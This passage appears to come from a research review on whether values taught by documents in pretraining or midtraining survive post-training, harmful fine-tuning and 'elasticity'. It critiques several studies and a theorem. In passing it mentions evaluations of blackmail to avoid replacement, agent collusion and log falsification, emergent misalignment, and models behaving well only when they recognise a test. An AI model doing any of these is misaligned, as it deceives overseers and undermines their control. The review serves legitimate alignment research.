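W₀ is the frozen matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its size. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a rank of 32 for the documents and 16 for the unrelated examples. They hoped the limit of 32 would force the model to learn general features from the documents instead of memorising phrases.

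The method could have overstated or understated the forgetting. What a model learns through a small correction to its weights may be easier to disturb than what pretraining has spread across all of them. But the later training was confined to an even smaller correction, and its peak learning rate was only a quarter as high. If the unrelated answers were also about 74 tokens long, 5,000 of them would contain less than a tenth as many tokens as the documents, which would mean that very little fine-tuning removed about a third of the score.

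In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the base version of the model on 5,400 documents and then, for post-training, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scored answers for general quality. Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning did not. One plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate somebody else's answers, while reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already tends to write. A prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly improve the scores, so there is little sign that the compassion had been suppressed rather than lost.

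Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the values they trained into their model faded more than those in Tice and colleagues' study because they trained on documents after instruction tuning instead of before it. That can't be the full explanation, since their reinforcement learning experiment started from the base model and supervised fine-tuning still lowered the scores. The difference could also come from their using about a hundredth of the value text in Tice and colleagues' late placements, updating fewer parameters, or judging written answers instead of choices between two options.

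### Documents about aligned AI before reasoning training

OpenAI tested whether value effects survive in a more capable model, with post-training closer to current practice. It trained three o4-mini-sized models, one on aligned documents, one on misaligned documents and a baseline on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions whose answers a program can check. They scored similarly in graduate-level science and competitive programming, so differences in general ability cannot explain the results.

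On Tice and colleagues' questions, the remaining gap was smaller for the textbook set, which was less similar to the training text. During reinforcement learning, the scores of the aligned model and the baseline stayed level or declined slightly, while the misaligned model's score rose and then fell, so the gap did not close steadily. In its introduction, OpenAI says the effects of misaligned documents tend to disappear during reasoning training, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

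The aligned and misaligned models scored alike on all but two of the seven chat tests. The aligned model did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. All three models improved on nearly every chat test during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the models had trained on.

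When the models acted as agents, the results varied by task. The aligned model did best on tests of collusion between agents and falsification of logs, but worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

### Forgetting or narrow generalisation

A missing gap on an agentic test could mean that post-training erased the lesson, or that the documents never affected that kind of behavior. Suppose they initially create a gap G on questions like those in the training text, and a smaller gap ρG on agentic tasks. If later training preserves a fraction R of both, the remaining gaps are

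near gap = R · G

far gap = R · ρ · G

With G = 36 points, R = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, an experimenter would find a gap of about 11 points on similar questions and about 2 points on agentic tasks. The 2-point gap would be easy to miss, and either more forgetting (a lower R) or narrower generalisation (a lower ρ) would make it disappear.

To separate them, researchers would have to run the chat and agentic tests soon after training on the value text and again after post-training. A base model cannot act as an agent without some post-training, so the early test could use a copy of each model briefly fine-tuned on neutral conversations. OpenAI reports how scores changed during reinforcement learning, but not whether the aligned and misaligned models differed on the chat and agentic tests when it began.

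The gap that remains on familiar questions is evidence against complete forgetting. The charter experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also gives some independent support for narrow generalisation. Documents that described the clauses had a weaker effect than documents that demonstrated them. The later fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects what the model learned from the documents.

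Other evidence points to both causes. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents lowered a base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which shows some generalisation beyond the dilemmas in the documents. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on these traits, although much of the effect on the dilemmas remained. But post-training also lowered the control's scores, so the gap could have narrowed without any model forgetting anything. Sam and colleagues found that some safety effects survived fine-tuning on mathematics, but these effects were on refusals, which are also close to what their safety text taught.

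In OpenAI's chat tests, the aligned and misaligned models scored about equally, but both did substantially better than the baseline on the blackmail and well-being tests. Some effect of midtraining therefore survived post-training, though it did not depend much on whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well. Without the baseline, the equal scores would have suggested that post-training had erased the effect of both sets of documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents helped by making alignment more prominent. If so, the model may have needed fewer examples to learn good behavior during reinforcement learning.

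The baseline is an imperfect control, though, because it skipped the extra stage and so trained on 340 million fewer tokens than the other two models. A control trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction and news articles would show whether the subject of the documents mattered. On the agentic tests, all three models scored alike on average, and comparison with the baseline doesn't show whether post-training erased the lesson or the lesson never carried over to that kind of task.

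OpenAI presents the work as early negative results on one kind of document and lists several reasons why others might do better. The first is that 340 million tokens may be too few. That is about two thirds of what Tice and colleagues used in their late placements, where a large effect survived a different kind of post-training. The number of tokens alone is therefore unlikely to explain the different results. More of the same fiction might widen the gap on similar questions, but if the problem is narrow generalisation, it would do little for agentic tasks. Documents that demonstrate good behavior in such tasks, or that reason about a developer's published rules, would be a better use of the tokens.

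The stage at which the value text was added may be another reason. OpenAI chose midtraining because changes there are easier to test safely than changes to pretraining, and developers are more likely to adopt them. Minder and colleagues' chemistry test gives some support for adding the text earlier, but nobody has tried that with a model of this size and a full reasoning pipeline.

Finally, the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. Hundreds of thousands of stories and articles about AI systems facing temptation could teach a model what an alignment test looks like, whether or not the systems in them behave well. The model might then behave well because it recognises a test, which would explain why good and bad examples had such similar effects in chat. If so, the higher chat scores would overstate how well the model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

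## Elasticity: whether models return to what most of their data taught

Elasticity is the claim that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behavior taught by its larger, earlier dataset. If it is true, developers have a strong reason to put value text into pretraining, because what a model learns only in fine-tuning will tend to disappear. The claim comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which supports it with a theorem and a series of fine-tuning experiments. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

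A model is called elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its original behavior with far less data than was used to align it.

### The theorem

Ji and colleagues start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, stores a token to which the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The average code length is therefore the training loss in different units. They treat training as the joint compression of several datasets and ask what happens to each when a little more text is added.

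They picture a dataset as a branching tree in which every path of zeros and ones is a possible response. A model of limited size learns the tree only down to a certain depth. If γ_i is the compressed length of dataset i divided by its original length, and M is the number of endpoints in the shortened tree, the normalised compression rate is

Γ_i = log M − γ_i

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller D₃ (later fine-tuning). It assumes that:

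- the model's probabilities match those of the pooled data, with each dataset weighted by its size;
- the three datasets don't overlap and are statistically independent of one another;
- in each dataset, the probabilities of the responses follow the same Pareto distribution, with a few common responses and many rare ones.

With k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, the result is

dΓ₂/dl = Θ(k · dΓ₁/dl)

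where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If pretraining data outweighs alignment data a thousandfold, new text changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further than the stiff one.

They also state that both derivatives are positive, and interpret this as both datasets being compressed less well. This part doesn't hold up. By the formula, a higher Γ means better compression, although they describe lower values as better. More importantly, the two derivatives can't have the same sign when D₃ is very small. Before the new text arrives, the pooled model is already the best possible fit to D₁ and D₂ together, so a tiny addition leaves their combined fit unchanged to a first approximation:

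|D₁| · ΔΓ₁ + |D₂| · ΔΓ₂ ≈ 0

If one dataset loses, the other must gain. The published proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps, which appears to be why both derivatives came out positive.

Suppose 100,000 documents show AI systems facing a choice, and the system is honest in 20% of them. A developer adds 1,000 value documents in which it is honest 90% of the time. A model that matches the pooled frequencies gives honesty a probability of 20.69%. Training on another 100 documents, with the system honest in half of them, raises this to 20.72%. The model now fits the value documents slightly better and the original 100,000 slightly worse, and the average change in fit per document is about a hundred times greater for the value documents. If the system had been honest in only 10% of the new documents, the probability would have fallen to 20.68%, and the model would have fit the value documents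 worse.

The inverse relation to size is right, but it makes small datasets easier to move in either direction. Later training can weaken or strengthen a value, depending on what the later text teaches. In the theorem's setting, where the new text is unrelated to everything else, the small dataset gains a little because the new text makes the large one less dominant.

The theorem also can't explain why a model would return to its *earlier* training in particular, since a pooled model would be the same if the alignment data had come first. It gives a ratio but no absolute size, so a change a thousand times larger than a negligible one may still be too small to notice.

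### Resistance

The case for elasticity therefore depends more on the experiments. Ji and colleagues first tested what they call resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on one dataset at a time, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then collected answers from each checkpoint and trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. If models resist alignment, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers should be easier than the reverse.

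The table shows the training losses for each dataset, averaged over the three models and three pairs of checkpoints. Each gap is a difference within a single comparison.

| Fine-tuning data | Later checkpoint, earlier answers | Earlier checkpoint, later answers | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.201 | 0.240 | 0.0033 | 0.0961 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.0002 | 0.0604 |
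| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.242 | 0.256 | 0.0007 | 0.0432 |

Training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint was easier than training it forward to a later one in all 27 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. But the average gap was smallest, at about 5% of the loss, for safe answers, the dataset closest to values. A simpler explanation than a pull towards pretraining is that the later checkpoint had already trained on everything that shaped the earlier one, while the earlier checkpoint had never seen the later data. None of the comparisons involved the original pretrained model, so they don't show that the models were returning to it.

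### Rebound

The second set of experiments concerns rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the models continued film reviews, and the score was the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive. In the other, they answered questions from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored the answers for safety.

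Models with more positive training started with higher scores, fell faster, and then levelled off. Some of this is expected, since a model with a higher score has further to fall. But Ji and colleagues also report that models with more positive training ended up worse after the negative examples, which a higher starting score does not explain.

The pattern recurred when they replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second step with preference training, and when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, it was stronger in the larger ones, and it also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter one. It also grew with more pretraining, across TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. This trend would matter for current runs, which are much longer. However, Kim and colleagues found that checkpoints from later in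 pretraining generally forget more when trained further, so the trend needn't reflect a pull towards the original data.

The main weakness of the rebound experiments is the choice of later data. Training on negative reviews teaches a model to write them, so when its score falls and levels off, it may have returned to its pretrained behavior or it may have learned the new task. The theorem doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it assumes independent datasets and these were direct opposites. Showing a return requires later training on data unrelated to the behavior being tested. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and alignment.

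### Which dataset does value text belong to?

Elasticity implies that value text should be hard to dislodge if it is part of a huge pretraining corpus, but should be the first thing to shift if it is a small dataset of its own. The steep decline in compassion scores in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study would fit the second case, but it also fits ordinary forgetting.

Elasticity is hard to apply when value text makes up 1% of the corpus and is spread evenly through pretraining, as in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues. If the value text is counted with the rest of the pretraining data, it belongs to a dataset of about 550 billion tokens, roughly 140 times the size of their 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data. If it is counted separately, it comes to 5.5 billion tokens, only slightly more than the fine-tuning data, so size gives little reason to expect one to outlast the other.

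The theorem doesn't specify whether value text counts as part of the large corpus or as a small dataset of its own, but the two descriptions don't contradict each other. The fit to a whole corpus is an average, so it can stay almost constant while the fit to one hundredth of the corpus changes a great deal. The stability of the corpus therefore doesn't protect the value text inside it. Support from the other 99% could. If ordinary documents lead the model to make the same predictions as the value text, later training can't change the fit to the value text without also changing the fit to those documents. If they don't, the value text is in effect a small dataset scattered through a large one.

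Spreading the value documents out is therefore not enough to make them part of the larger dataset that a model may return to. Ordinary text supports some values more than others. A developer could estimate this support by briefly training a checkpoint on ordinary text alone and measuring whether its loss on each kind of value document rises or falls.

### A direct test on values

Tice and colleagues gave their post-trained models another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice training (about 700 gradient steps), the kind of test that the rebound experiments lacked. They kept the settings of the original fine-tuning, including its peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. If alignment is elastic, misalignment rates should have drifted back towards those of the base models.

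They generally stayed where they were, and Tice and colleagues report no evidence of elasticity in this setting.

How much this result counts depends on how far each model could have moved. The table compares misalignment rates in percent on the first set of questions before and after post-training:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
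| Control | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

The model trained without text about AI had almost no distance to return, and the model trained with aligned documents had only 3 or 4 points to regain. The control had 10 points to lose without a system prompt, but only about 4 with a prompt closer to the one used for base models. Only the model trained with misaligned documents had a large distance to return, 24 points, so most of the evidence against elasticity comes from that model.

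The later training was also fairly mild, since the multiple-choice questions were already familiar and the Python exercises came from the same family of post-training data as the original fine-tuning. This training may have reinforced the assistant's existing behavior instead of disrupting it. Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment pretraining robustly changes a model's final tendencies. But the control was stable too, so the result doesn't show that value text made a model more robust.

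A sharper test would take the model that had aligned documents only in midtraining and train it further on ordinary web text. Its rate was 6.0% before post-training and 24.2% afterwards. The rate would fall towards 6% if the model returned to its state before post-training, but rise towards the control's 44.7% if it returned to what most of its data had taught. Few other models in the study offer such a clear contrast between these two readings of elasticity.

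### The result that disappeared

The December 2025 draft of the same study reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python training, the control and the model trained with misaligned documents returned to their base-model rates, while the model trained with aligned documents became more aligned. The draft presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data, and as a reason to start shaping values before post-training.

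The researchers repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, and the effect disappeared. In a note added to the online summary, they wrote that they were still investigating why the first results had shown such clear trends, but were convinced these were mostly noise. They described the increase in data as about a hundredfold, but the 728 million tokens in the February 2026 paper are only about six times the 120 million in the draft, so the size of the first test is uncertain.

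The models and documents had also changed, so no single change can account for the different result, though noise remains the most plausible explanation.

The draft's figures already gave some cause for doubt. Without a system prompt, the control's misalignment rate was 41% before post-training and 46% after it, so post-training had produced no improvement for later training to erase. For the model trained on misaligned documents, the rates were 61% and 60%. The aligned model's rate had risen from 4% to 35%, so it did have room to return. But a return to 4% would have been hard to explain by dataset size, since the documents responsible for that rate came to only 500 million tokens, far fewer than the post-training data.

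The researchers have dropped the December result, so citing it as evidence that values are elastic is a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the February paper's introduction still gives elasticity as a reason to expect early tendencies to last, while the paper's own negative result is in an appendix.

### Narrow harmful fine-tuning

The effect of aligned documents survived neutral training but not harmful training. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. To test whether aligned documents protect against this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Each dataset pairs innocent questions with subtly harmful answers.

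The researchers trained rank-32 corrections to all the attention and feed-forward weights, then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model with aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Misalignment rates on the two-option dilemmas also rose substantially in every model, even though the aligned documents had worked best on these questions.

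This is hard to reconcile with the hope that including value text in pretraining makes its effects last. The aligned documents made up 1% of the model's training data before post-training, and a narrow set of bad answers still overrode their effect. The result fits better with the corrected theorem, in which the model's fit to a small dataset changes readily and the content of the new text determines the direction. Harmful advice in the assistant's voice teaches the model something about the assistant, while Python exercises have no bearing on whether an AI system should seek power.

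General examples of good behaviour may also be the wrong kind of text for this purpose. O'Brien and colleagues' documents addressed the situation directly and did limit the spread of harmful advice, but not reliably across model sizes. Their method is worth testing further but can't yet be relied on as a defence.
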